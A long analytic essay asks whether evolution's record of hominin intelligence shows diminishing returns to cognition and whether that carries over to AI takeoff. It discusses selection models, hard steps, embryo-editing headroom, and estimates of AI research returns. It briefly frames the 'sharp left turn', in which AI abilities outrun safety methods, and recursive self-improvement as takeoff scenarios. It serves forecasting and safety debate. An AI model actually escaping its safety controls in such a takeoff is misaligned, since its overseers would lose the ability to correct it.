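*What is Algernon's Law?* quotes a principle from Yudkowsky: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple change made people much cleverer and also helped them reproduce, selection would probably have made it already. Gwern calls this the Algernon argument and has applied it to drugs that supposedly improve thinking. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation greatly increases the intelligence of a mouse and then of a man, but the gains do not last.

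Bostrom and colleagues apply the principle by asking why we have not already evolved any given enhancement that someone proposes. They accept three kinds of answer.

The first is that the trade-offs have changed. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the body's energy, which was dangerous when food was scarce. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and caesarean sections make a large head less dangerous at birth, so slightly more brain growth might be worthwhile. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Nobody fully understands what sleep does, so we can't tell whether the reason for it has gone away.

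Evolution may also have been unable to produce the change. Selection doesn't favor a harmful step because it could lead to a beneficial one later, so a population may get stuck where every small change reduces fitness. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection can't gradually remove it.

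The remaining answer is that we want something other than as many descendants as possible. Contraception is useful to people even though selection would never favour it. Mathematical ability may be similar if it contributes more to science than to family size.

The Algernon argument is strongest against single changes with large effects. Suppose a variant added five IQ points with no drawbacks, and people one standard deviation above average had 0.5% more children. The variant would spread from 10% to 90% in about 2,600 generations, or 66,000 years. Under the same selection, drift would largely determine the fate of a variant that added a tenth of a point. We should therefore expect to find many weak improvements and few strong ones in living people, which is what GWAS have found. Even if the argument doesn't apply to any one of 500 weak edits to an embryo, it could still apply to their combined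 effect if some drawback appears only when ability rises a long way.

### How far the straight line extends

All the headroom estimates assume that a variant's effect stays the same however many favourable variants a person already has. This assumption works well within today's range. Visscher and colleagues say that both GWAS and selection experiments point to mostly additive variation, and cattle breeders predict milk yield successfully with additive models. Hsu's evolutionary explanation is that sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants in every generation, so selection responds mainly to variants that help in many different genomes.

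Additive prediction also holds some way into the extremes. The retired basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is about seven standard deviations taller than average and has no hormonal disorder, has a genetic score for height more than four standard deviations above average. Selective breeding has taken maize and chickens much further beyond their original range. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the increase in chickens' weight at about 40 standard deviations.

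Breeders had an advantage that an editor would lack, though, because they worked in small steps and the animals that could not survive or reproduce dropped out in each generation. The post acknowledges this and recommends that the first edited children stay close to the limits of natural variation. An editor who made all the changes at once would be relying on measurements from people who differ by only a few standard deviations.

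A slight bend in the line would matter a great deal at that distance. Suppose the additive sum predicts a gain of x standard deviations, but the actual gain is

x − x²/20

Someone with a predicted gain of 2 standard deviations would gain 1.8, a shortfall of three IQ points. A predicted gain of 10 would yield 5, and a predicted gain of 20 would yield nothing. The bend would be hard to detect in present data. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, people two standard deviations above average on the score would fall short of the prediction by only about 0.3 IQ points, and a small change in how the test converts answers into IQ could hide that.

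Hsu's other reason for expecting additive effects makes the extrapolation less safe. Interactions between uncommon variants contribute little to the differences between people, because few people carry both variants. If two variants each make up 1% of the copies at their locations in the genome, only about one person in 2,500 carries both. Variants' effects can therefore look additive in a population even if interactions between them would matter in a genome designed to combine hundreds of variants. Visscher and colleagues warn that harmful interactions may have gone unnoticed for this reason, and that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

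The geneticist Ewan Birney doubts the additive model even for choosing among embryos. In *Why using genetic risk scores on embryos is wrong*, he points out that the model averages over a whole population, whereas one couple's children can inherit only four combinations at each place in the genome. The sibling comparisons described earlier partly address this objection, since the score for cognitive performance kept most of its usual effect within families, but they don't show whether the model would hold for genomes unlike any that exist.

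The additive sum could also be too low. Visscher and colleagues describe treatments for sickle cell disease that edit the DNA that controls one gene, which increases a useful form of haemoglobin much more than the common variant at the same place does. Other natural variants may also make only small adjustments to genes that editing could change much more.

### Headroom and diminishing returns

Present humans are fairly clearly not at the maximum possible intelligence. Some living people have genomes that predispose them to score far above average on IQ tests, and the average person could in principle have a similar genome. This counts against the view that human brains are so close to a ceiling that they can hardly be improved.

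Returns may not stay constant beyond the present level. The headroom sum assumes that the thousandth favourable copy adds as much as the first. Real variants also differ in strength. The strongest common ones add about 0.3 IQ points per copy and the average one perhaps 0.1, so if an editor began with the strongest, the return per edit would fall by two-thirds by the time they reached average ones, even if all the effects added up perfectly. The Illinois maize went far beyond its original range, but the response to each unit of selection fell steeply.

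The remaining variants also differ from the improvements in Yudkowsky's argument. They are alternative versions of DNA in brains that already work, and many may be small adjustments that were never strongly selected for. Once a population had all the favourable ones, any further gain would need new mutations, as the early growth of the hominin neocortex may have needed *ARHGAP11B*. We can't learn how many such mutations are possible, or how much each would add, from the variants people carry today.

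## Can the pace of evolution reveal the returns to intelligence?

The pace of hominin evolution depended on how much each mutation improved cognition and on how much that improvement increased reproduction. A steady pace therefore doesn't show that cognitive returns were steady. They could have fallen substantially if intelligence was also becoming more useful for leaving descendants.

### Separating ability from fitness

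Suppose each favourable mutation adds c units of cognitive ability, and each unit of ability raises reproductive success by b. Then c is the cognitive return on a mutation, b is the fitness return on cognition, and the mutation's selection coefficient is

s = b × c

A new mutation has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation. If M useful mutations arise in a given period, about 2sM of them reach fixation, and each adds c. So

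ability gained = 2sM × c = 2M × b × c²

The table compares two periods in which 1,000 useful mutations arise.

| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Ability added by each mutation (c) | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Extra reproductive success per point (b) | 1% | 4% |
| Selection coefficient (s) | 1% | 2% |
| Mutations that reach fixation | 20 | 40 |
| Total ability gained | 20 points | 20 points |

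The cognitive return halves, but ability rises as fast as before because the later mutations have twice the reproductive advantage and spread in half the time. To a geneticist, they even look better than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's premise about weak mutations holds in both periods, but it limits only the product of b and c, so a large enough b can keep a mutation spreading however small c becomes.

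The same problem arises if hominins evolved through selection on existing variants, because the genetic variance depends on c² and the selection gradient is b in different units.

The supply of useful mutations, M, is also unknown. It could fall as a population uses up the simple improvements, or rise if a larger brain has more features that mutations can adjust. If M halves and nothing else changes, evolution slows to half its speed, even though each successful mutation adds as much ability as before. This is another kind of diminishing return, because improvements become rarer.

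The model assumes that more ability always helped. If hominins instead adapted quickly to a best brain size that rose slowly, as the rates of brain growth suggest, the pace of evolution mainly reflects how fast that best size changed and contains very little information about c.

### Did intelligence become more valuable?

Yudkowsky accepts that selection on hominin brains almost certainly intensified. His argument from brain size also supports this, since he infers that better algorithms raised the reproductive value of extra brain tissue. Part of that rise could have come from the same amount of tissue producing more ability, which would not change b. The rest would have come from the same amount of ability improving reproduction more.

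The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a stronger version of this point in 2018. He argued that selection on chimpanzees has had little to do with making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The abilities that later made humans successful were almost irrelevant to the problems a chimpanzee faces, so small changes might have greatly improved those abilities without selection favouring the changes. A skill's usefulness to distant descendants has no effect on whether selection favours it now. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when the whole group gains a lot.

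If Christiano is right, hominins improved quickly because selection had just begun to favor something new, and the easy improvements were still available. Selective breeders see fast progress for the same reason when they start on a trait that nobody has bred for. A few million years of rapid gains would then be evidence about the first improvements in general ability, and later ones could be much harder.

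Yudkowsky replied in a later online exchange that the example is still informative. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it did not have time to add very many. If a modest number of changes to an ape brain produced a mind that can handle nuclear physics as well as flint tools, then such changes exist, whatever selection was favouring at the time. This is a good argument that c was large at some point in hominin evolution, but it does not show that c stayed large.

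*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, examines Christiano's argument in more detail. Ngo asks why chimpanzees, which have fairly good general and social skills, have so little language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Probability | Quantity in the model |
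|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | b is low until other abilities improve |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | b is low for individuals |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | M or c is low until other abilities improve |

The first two explanations, which together get 85%, are about the fitness return. If either is right, b could have risen sharply in our lineage without any change in how hard it is to improve a brain.

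Ngo has doubts about the second explanation, although he gives it the highest probability. Language needs a listener who trusts the speaker, so one individual with a talent for it may gain nothing. But other kinds of cooperation face similar obstacles, and chimpanzees do help one another. Helping can begin among relatives, who share genes, and then spread. If simple culture would have been even more useful than helping, it is odd that chimpanzees evolved helping but not culture.

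In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that simple changes must have been enough, since humans did evolve. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce, far less than the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. He also proposed a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for many generations, always from those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human evolution. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump, and he called Christiano's argument plausible "but far from fully convincing".

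Culture could have raised b by a large factor. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that in most species, only genes carry information to the next generation, so everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Suppose such an animal learns ten useful skills in its lifetime, while a human child can copy 200 from the adults nearby. A mutation that makes learning 1% faster gives the animal an extra tenth of a skill and the child two extra skills. If the skills are equally useful, b has risen twentyfold, and c could fall by more than three-quarters without slowing evolution.

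However, we don't know that better learning started this process. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that an unusual trait of modern humans must have caused our success. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks that dogs split from wolves because the ancestors of chihuahuas had some hidden extra harmlessness. Human children may likewise have become good at absorbing knowledge because their ancestors already lived among people with a lot to teach.

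Sexual selection could have raised b automatically as c fell. If everyone in a group prefers the cleverest partner, reproductive success depends on rank. Suppose every difference in ability within the group halves. A mutation with half its former effect still moves its carrier past the same number of rivals, so s does not change. Since c has halved, b must have doubled. Ability then rises half as fast as before, whereas with a fixed b it would rise a quarter as fast.

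Competition for food or status can work in the same way, though it is unclear how important it was. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, contests between individuals led to brains that used more energy than could be sustained. The ancient DNA results show at least that selection on variants linked to cognition can strengthen and fade within a few thousand years.

Yudkowsky grants some of this but thinks that it takes "a baroque interpretation of the graph of brain sizes" to find diminishing returns in the record. He has a point, because b would have to rise by about the right amount to hide the fall in c. But once we accept that b rose, evolution should have sped up in proportion if cognitive returns were constant.

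We can compare this with the fossils if we let brain growth stand in for ability. After adjusting for body mass, brains grew between 1 and 2.3 times as fast after *Homo erectus* as before, depending on which dates we use for the earlier species. With a constant supply of mutations,

later c ÷ earlier c = √(change in pace ÷ change in b)

If b rose 2.3-fold or less, returns could have been constant. If b rose tenfold, c must have fallen to between 32% and 48% of its earlier value. Yudkowsky also considers that selection on brains may have become a thousand times as strong, in which case c would have fallen to between 3% and 5% of its earlier value.

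Yudkowsky would answer that ability rose much more than brain size did, so the pace of improvement did increase with selection. To check this, we would need to measure ability itself.

### The problem of scale

Whether ability rose steadily depends on the scale we use to measure it. Imagine three species, each descended from the one before, that can plan two, four and six steps ahead. If each step is a choice between two actions, the species must compare 4, 16 and 64 possible sequences, respectively.

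| Measure of ability | First species | Second species | Third species | Later gain compared with earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps planned ahead | 2 | 4 | 6 | The same |
| Sequences compared | 4 | 16 | 64 | Four times as large |
| Percentage increase in steps | – | 100% | 50% | Half as large |

All three rows describe the same animals and rank them in the same order. But if each transition took a million years, whether the returns on evolutionary time were constant, increasing or diminishing depends on which row we use.

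We could make any history of rising ability into a straight line by giving each ancestor a score equal to its date. A straight line is therefore evidence about returns only if we have a separate reason to use the scale that produces it. The scale might, for example, measure something with a natural unit, such as the number of useful inventions a group of a given size makes in a century. We have no such measurements for extinct hominins.

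Selection coefficients avoid this problem only because they don't measure ability. If we switch from counting steps to counting sequences, c increases and b decreases to match, while s stays the same. Even if we knew the selection coefficient of every mutation that spread among hominins, we would still need a scale of ability to say whether c had fallen.

Yudkowsky tries to get around the difficulty by asking how the world would look if returns had diminished strongly. He expects that other species would nearly have caught up with us. Testing this requires a much less precise scale, because we only have to say which species is ahead and roughly how far behind the others are.

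### Why other species did not catch up

Suppose the first gain in cognition takes one unit of time and each later gain takes twice as long as the last. After 31 units, the leading species has made five gains, and a species that started 16 units later has made four. If every gain took one unit instead, the leader would have made 31 gains and the follower 15. With strongly diminishing returns, a late start matters much less, and we should expect to find close rivals.

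This works only if both species are evolving in the same direction. If extra cognition was worth a hundredth as much to chimpanzees as to early hominins, chimpanzees would need 600 million years to make the gains hominins made in six million, even with the same cognitive return on each mutation. The absence of talking chimpanzees could therefore be due to a low b in their lineage rather than a high c in ours.

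Genes also don't move between distant species. Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with economic growth, where a poorer country can grow faster than a rich one by importing what the rich one has already discovered. Chimpanzees could not acquire hominin mutations, so they depended on mutations in their own lineage, under conditions that may have favored other traits.

The first species to become very intelligent can also prevent a second from doing so. Modern humans spread across most of the world in well under 100,000 years, a short time for a brain to evolve. A species a million years behind us would have been close by evolutionary standards, but we would still have taken its food and territory long before it caught up. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions and are now firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If this usually happens, most civilisations will find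 no equally intelligent species around them, whether or not returns to intelligence diminish.

Poison is a poor comparison for intelligence because a very poisonous snake doesn't stop a frog from evolving its own poison, and the snake can't use its poison to take over the frog's habitat.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of this kind of blocking from much earlier in the history of life. Bacteria evolved the ability to get energy from light at least twice, once with the pigment retinal and once with chlorophyll. According to modelling the paper cites, the two systems have opposite strengths, so neither can drive out the other, but together they leave no room for a third. An ability may therefore have evolved only once or twice because the first species to have it took the available space.

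They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates more widely, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the best candidate for such a species, although researchers still disagree about whether modern humans caused their extinction.

Neanderthals are only partly an independent case, because they inherited a fairly large brain from an ancestor they shared with us. The gap between hominins and other animals is still wide. Ngo points out that no other animal has even a simple language, including parrots, which can easily form words. Humans can't have blocked parrots from developing one in the tens of millions of years before we existed. Either such a language was of little use to them, or it was hard to evolve from the brains they had.

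### Hard steps and the view from a lucky planet

Shulman and Bostrom use two hypothetical universes to illustrate the selection effect described earlier. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and in the other only one in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

Philosophers disagree about what to infer from this. The self-sampling assumption says we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers. Our existence then gives no reason to prefer either universe, since all observers in both come from planets where evolution produced them. Another view adds the self-indication assumption, which says that our existence favours theories on which there are more observers. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, even before we look at the fossil record.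 Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.

Anyone who rejects the second assumption has to rely on evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. Animals outside our line of descent provide some, because we could exist without them. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet the last ancestor they shared with us was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. So evolution can produce impressive animal intelligence from a very simple nervous system more than once on the same planet.

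Shulman and Bostrom warn that these brains may not be easy to improve further. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods don't extend to most other problems, and a crow's abilities might have similar limits. In lecture slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the animal evidence:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- It takes a very unlikely step to get there from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus.
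- The brain of the common ancestor happened to be unusually easy to extend, and we notice it only because we descend from it.

The third possibility directly affects the estimate of c. If brains on most planets stop improving early but brains on a few can keep improving, all observers will descend from those few. They will find good cognitive returns in their own evolutionary past, even if returns are poor for most kinds of brain.

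The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea of very unlikely steps in 1983. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a *hard step* as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time", where the allowed time is how long the planet can support life.

The successful lockpickers described earlier spent as long on the easier locks as on the harder ones, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the harder lock is equally likely to open at any time in the next 200 hours and the easier one at any time in the next 20, and somebody opens both within two hours. The chance that the harder lock opens in any given six minutes is 1 in 2,000, and for the easier lock it is 1 in 200. So the chance that the harder lock takes about an hour and a half and the easier one about half an hour is 1 in 400,000, and the chance of the reverse is the same.

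Yudkowsky's claim that hard steps should be evenly spread comes from a 1998 argument by Robin Hanson. If there are n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, the average gap between them is T/(n + 1), and the chance that a particular gap is shorter than x is

1 − (1 − x/T)^n

Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart. If the Earth is habitable for about five billion years, five hard steps should be 0.83 billion years apart on average.

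On the same assumptions, a hard step has about a 0.7% chance of taking less than 6.5 million years, the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. The chance is about 5% for the 50 million years that Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. He concludes that improvement from chimpanzee-like intelligence to ours was probably about as easy as it looks.

But the calculation depends on when the wait began. Carter's original list had only two hard steps, and one was a "final breakthrough in cerebral development". Every list in the survey by Mills and colleagues includes the origin of humans. On these lists, the previous hard step was the origin of animals more than 500 million years ago, and a wait that long is not suspiciously short. Perhaps human intelligence needed a lineage with a rare combination of skilful hands, social groups and an adaptable brain.

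Even so, a narrower version of Yudkowsky's conclusion holds. Once our ancestors had the right combination, they improved quickly, and no further step is likely to have needed a long run of luck. We can't tell how many other lineages never acquired that combination.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that each candidate step could not happen until the environment allowed it. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's level of oxygen, and fires in the open air need about 88%. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far. They add that steps may look unique because competitors died out without leaving a trace. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved hard steps.

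In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that they have not explained why the steps are so evenly spaced, or why the gaps are about as long as the time the Earth has left. He thinks that without hard steps, this could only be a remarkable coincidence. But the pattern rests on only five dates, and researchers chose the candidate steps partly for their importance to us.

We don't need steady or increasing cognitive returns to explain why humans have no intellectual equals, whether or not human intelligence was a hard step. If it was, we have no equals because no other species was as lucky. If it was likely once there was enough oxygen, we may have no equals because we evolved it first.

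### Models that the record still rules out

The evidence counts against the most pessimistic view, that every gain in ability takes ten times as much effort as the last. Under the model, if ability rises at a constant pace and the supply of mutations doesn't change, s × c must stay constant, so whenever c falls to a tenth of its value, s must rise tenfold.

That can't happen many times. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage much below 0.01% spreads little better than a neutral one, and an advantage above 10% would be extraordinary for a series of mutations. Between those limits, s can rise a thousandfold, which is enough for c to fall to a tenth of its value three times. If c only halves with each gain, it can do so about ten times. Standing variation or a larger supply of mutations would raise both numbers somewhat, although over millions of years evolution also needs new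 mutations.

The record also shows that human intelligence can't have depended on hundreds of separate improvements in brain design that were each very unlikely to occur in time, even if we allow for the fact that we could only observe a success. If there are n such hard steps, the chance that they are all complete with a fifth of the habitable period still to come is 0.8^n. This is 33% for five steps, but about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred.

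Strongly increasing returns are also hard to reconcile with the record. If c had risen tenfold while b and the supply of mutations stayed the same, improvement would have become a hundred times as fast. Brain growth relative to body mass became at most 2.3 times as fast, which under the same assumptions would allow c to rise by only about 50%. c could have risen more if ability grew faster than brain size or if b fell. But most of the changes proposed for hominins, such as more culture and more social competition, would have raised b, which would mean a smaller increase in c.

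## Does the evidence from evolution carry over to AI takeoff?

Natural selection and engineering improve minds in different ways, so returns that held for one may not hold for the other. The fossil and genetic evidence suggests that improvement did not become ten times harder with every gain, but that conclusion is about mutations in apes. To apply it to AI, forecasters need a reason to think that what was easy for evolution will also be easy for engineers.

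### From selection to engineering

Yudkowsky's reason is that natural selection is a poor designer. Living things have evolved freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, for instance in the molecule that makes ATP, the chemical that powers cells. Wheels are efficient, but a partly evolved wheel is rarely useful, and selection can't plan ahead. An engineer can picture the whole wheel and build it. Yudkowsky therefore expects each step towards intelligence to be no harder for engineers than it was for selection.

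Yudkowsky tests the idea on an imaginary case in which engineers take eighty years to build AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus*. He says he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer over the first stage than the second.

We can put rough numbers on his astonishment. Evolution took at least 558 million years to get from the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from there to us. Engineers who did the first stage in eighty years would have covered about seven million years of evolution in each year of work. At that rate, the second stage would take about three months. It would take ninety years only if their progress relative to evolution became about 350 times slower.

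However, the premise only limits how hard each stage can be for engineers. The first stage could be far easier than its limit and the second only slightly easier. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility but thinks it unlikely, because no observation suggests that difficulty for engineers and difficulty for evolution diverge at that point. He also compares human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake, because the two species share most of their brain structures. He argues that engineers who could build a chimpanzee-level mind shouldn't get stuck on the step to human intelligence.

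The comparison of times is weak because time is a poor measure of how much selection a step required, as the slow growth of hominin brains showed. Much of the selection in the first 558 million years also acted on fins, lungs and immune systems. The shared brain structures are better evidence, but only if engineers build something like a brain.

The ceiling is plausible but not certain. Selection tests every animal's whole design in the real world for a lifetime, for free, while engineers have to pay for their experiments and decide what to measure. Yudkowsky himself notes that engineers had not yet built a machine that could fully copy itself, as the earliest living things could.

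### AI did not pass through a *Homo erectus* stage

Nobody can check the eighty-and-ninety-year case against history, because AI systems have acquired their abilities in a different order from our ancestors. *Homo erectus* made handaxes, found food and raised children, but left no writing. AI systems could write essays and software before they could do most of what *Homo erectus* did.

AI models' abilities are still uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which one of its models could handle tasks lasting at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the testers could measure. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tried on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

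Yudkowsky anticipated something like this in a footnote. If he learned that the two stages had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* with a system unlike it, using methods that didn't extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. He gave chess programs as an example. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the evolutionary evidence applies only to AI that develops roughly as brains did. If a system can be excellent at programming and mediocre at office work, we can't infer from the short final stretch of human evolution which of its weaknesses will be slow to disappear.

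AI's uneven abilities also affect when takeoff could start. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be exceptionally good at programming, and so might improve itself before it matched people at most other things. The start of takeoff would then depend on how good AI is at AI research, an ability no hominin was ever selected for.

### What slowed evolution, and whether it slows AI

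Evolution's slowness does not by itself rule out a comparison with AI takeoff. If some obstacle made every step a million times slower, removing it would shorten 3.2 million and 1.8 million years to 3.2 and 1.8 years without changing the pattern of returns. The most important obstacles are those whose strength changed as evolution proceeded.

Chance was probably a fairly steady obstacle to evolution. Most useful mutations disappear by chance, whereas a research team that measures a small improvement can keep it. Teams still lose good ideas, because small gains are hard to distinguish from noise and some methods work well only in large systems. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. A team that tested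 it only on small runs might well abandon it.

AI developers also avoid most of the delays in evolution. A useful mutation takes thousands of years to spread, while a company can put an improvement into every copy of its next model within months. Engineers can also put two useful changes into the same design when one depends on the other, without waiting for the first to become common.

Some research must still be done in sequence, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment to do next. If a project consists of twenty experiments that each take a week and depend on the one before, a thousand extra researchers can't finish it in a month. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out the technology that lets work proceed in parallel.

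Computers don't have to fit through a birth canal, and their energy limits are much looser. The human brain uses 270 kilocalories a day, or about 13 watts, so a 130-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. Money and the supply of chips set the limit instead. A company will keep buying chips as long as each one earns more than it costs, much as natural selection favours giving the brain more energy as long as that energy does more for reproduction there than elsewhere in the body.

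Rising spending on AI is therefore as ambiguous as the growth of hominin brains. It is evidence about cognitive returns only if companies are buying more chips because each chip now produces more ability. They may instead be buying more because customers will pay more for the same ability.

Evolution and AI development differ most in what they select for. Evolution favoured intelligence only when it led to more descendants, and the strength of that link probably changed a great deal, as Christiano argued. AI developers train their systems directly to perform well, which should improve ability faster than selecting for it as a by-product, so evolution's average pace probably overstates the time engineers need. But a steady rise in hominin ability may have required the value of intelligence to rise enough to offset falling cognitive returns. There is no reason to expect the same coincidence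 in AI development, so the steadiness does not carry over.

### Culture and the human leap

A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead of the methods that keep it safe. People who expect one often compare it to the speed of human progress once culture began to accumulate. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities took off so suddenly because most animals' learning dies with them, and culture let humans stop losing it. According to Pope, AI development has no equivalent loss.

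Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself about twice a second. In a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation through teaching and imitation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, our ancestors' brains had been improving smoothly for a long time. Progress took off because what people learned no longer died with them, and no sudden improvement in the brain was needed.

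AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They already use most of their computing power to train a single large model, instead of breeding millions of small ones and deleting each after its lifetime. They train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old training would save little. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, training all the earlier models took only 11% as much computing power as training the new one.

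If Pope is right that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge, we have less reason to accept Yudkowsky's interpretation that a few changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in cognition. The argument from timing is less affected, because it concerns the gradual improvement that Pope accepts.

One reply is that culture could accumulate only because human brains can discover things nobody has taught them, as our ancestors did with metalworking. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued along these lines in 2025, and suggested that AI might jump ahead once it can learn in the same open-ended way. Current models get much of their knowledge from text written by people, so on this view AI may not yet have taken the step that mattered for humans.

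AI systems also discard some of what they learn. A model that spends a day working out how a company's software fits together will usually have to start again the next day unless somebody has saved notes for it. If a million copies each learned something useful in a day's work, and one model could combine what they learned, it would gain about 2,700 years of experience every day, although much of it would be repetitive. This is far below Pope's factor of a billion, but a takeoff doesn't need that much, since even a tenfold acceleration would fit ten years of progress into one.

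Pope accepts that takeoff could be fast for other reasons. AI systems could contribute more to AI research than people do, or could gather their own data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. Pope expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did, and thinks we should study them directly instead of reasoning from evolution. The same advice applies to anyone who finds evolution's slowness reassuring.

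### Measuring the returns to AI research

The most direct question is whether r exceeds the tipping point of 1 for AI, that is, whether software efficiency more than doubles when cumulative research doubles. In a 2025 forecast, Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson describes a common way to calculate it:

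r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power a new method needs to produce the same performance. Researchers disagree widely about how fast it is rising:

- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 1.9-fold a year.
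- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into a single scale of capability. They found faster gains than most earlier work had, at about sixfold a year.
- *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how quickly developers reduce the cost of a capability that some model already has. Participants in the online discussion calculated 16-fold to 26-fold for some levels of capability and gave reasons why the method overestimates progress.

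The table shows what each figure would imply if research inputs doubled or quadrupled every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs double | r if inputs quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold (*Catch up algorithmic progress*) | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The top row is probably too low for leading companies, because Patel and Han could test only public methods on small models. The bottom row is probably too high, because matching a known capability is easier than reaching it first. Developers can, for instance, train a small model on a stronger one's answers. Allowing for both biases still leaves values on both sides of 1.

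Even a good estimate of r from past data could be too high for a takeoff, because companies were increasing their computing power during that period. Davidson imagines a company that uses 10^25 operations to train a model in 2025 and three times as many in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. If these invented figures were typical, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Davidson guesses that the real effect is small and asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

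### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could continue for long. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argues that ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process can delay all the rest, and that large increases in computing power often produce modest increases in performance. His best-known example of the first point comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

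Chip research clearly has diminishing returns, but its r is not below 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of research produced nearly five doublings of density. This shows that r can be very high even when the research needed for further progress rises steeply. It doesn't show that AI software could improve itself, because chip research also needs factories and equipment that software can't replace.

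Thorstad's evidence on performance is hard to interpret because the size of the returns depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings have risen by roughly equal amounts each time computing power multiplied by a fixed factor, which looks like a poor return. But a 400-point rating lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured in odds.

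I think Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer.

For a takeoff to continue, r has to stay above 1 after the takeoff begins. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each tenfold gain in efficiency. It would reach 1 after four such gains, and progress would slow down from then on. By that time software would already be 10,000 times as efficient, so a takeoff could happen even if diminishing returns eventually ended it.

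### Evidence from inside an AI company

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an attempt by the evaluation group METR to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI assistance.

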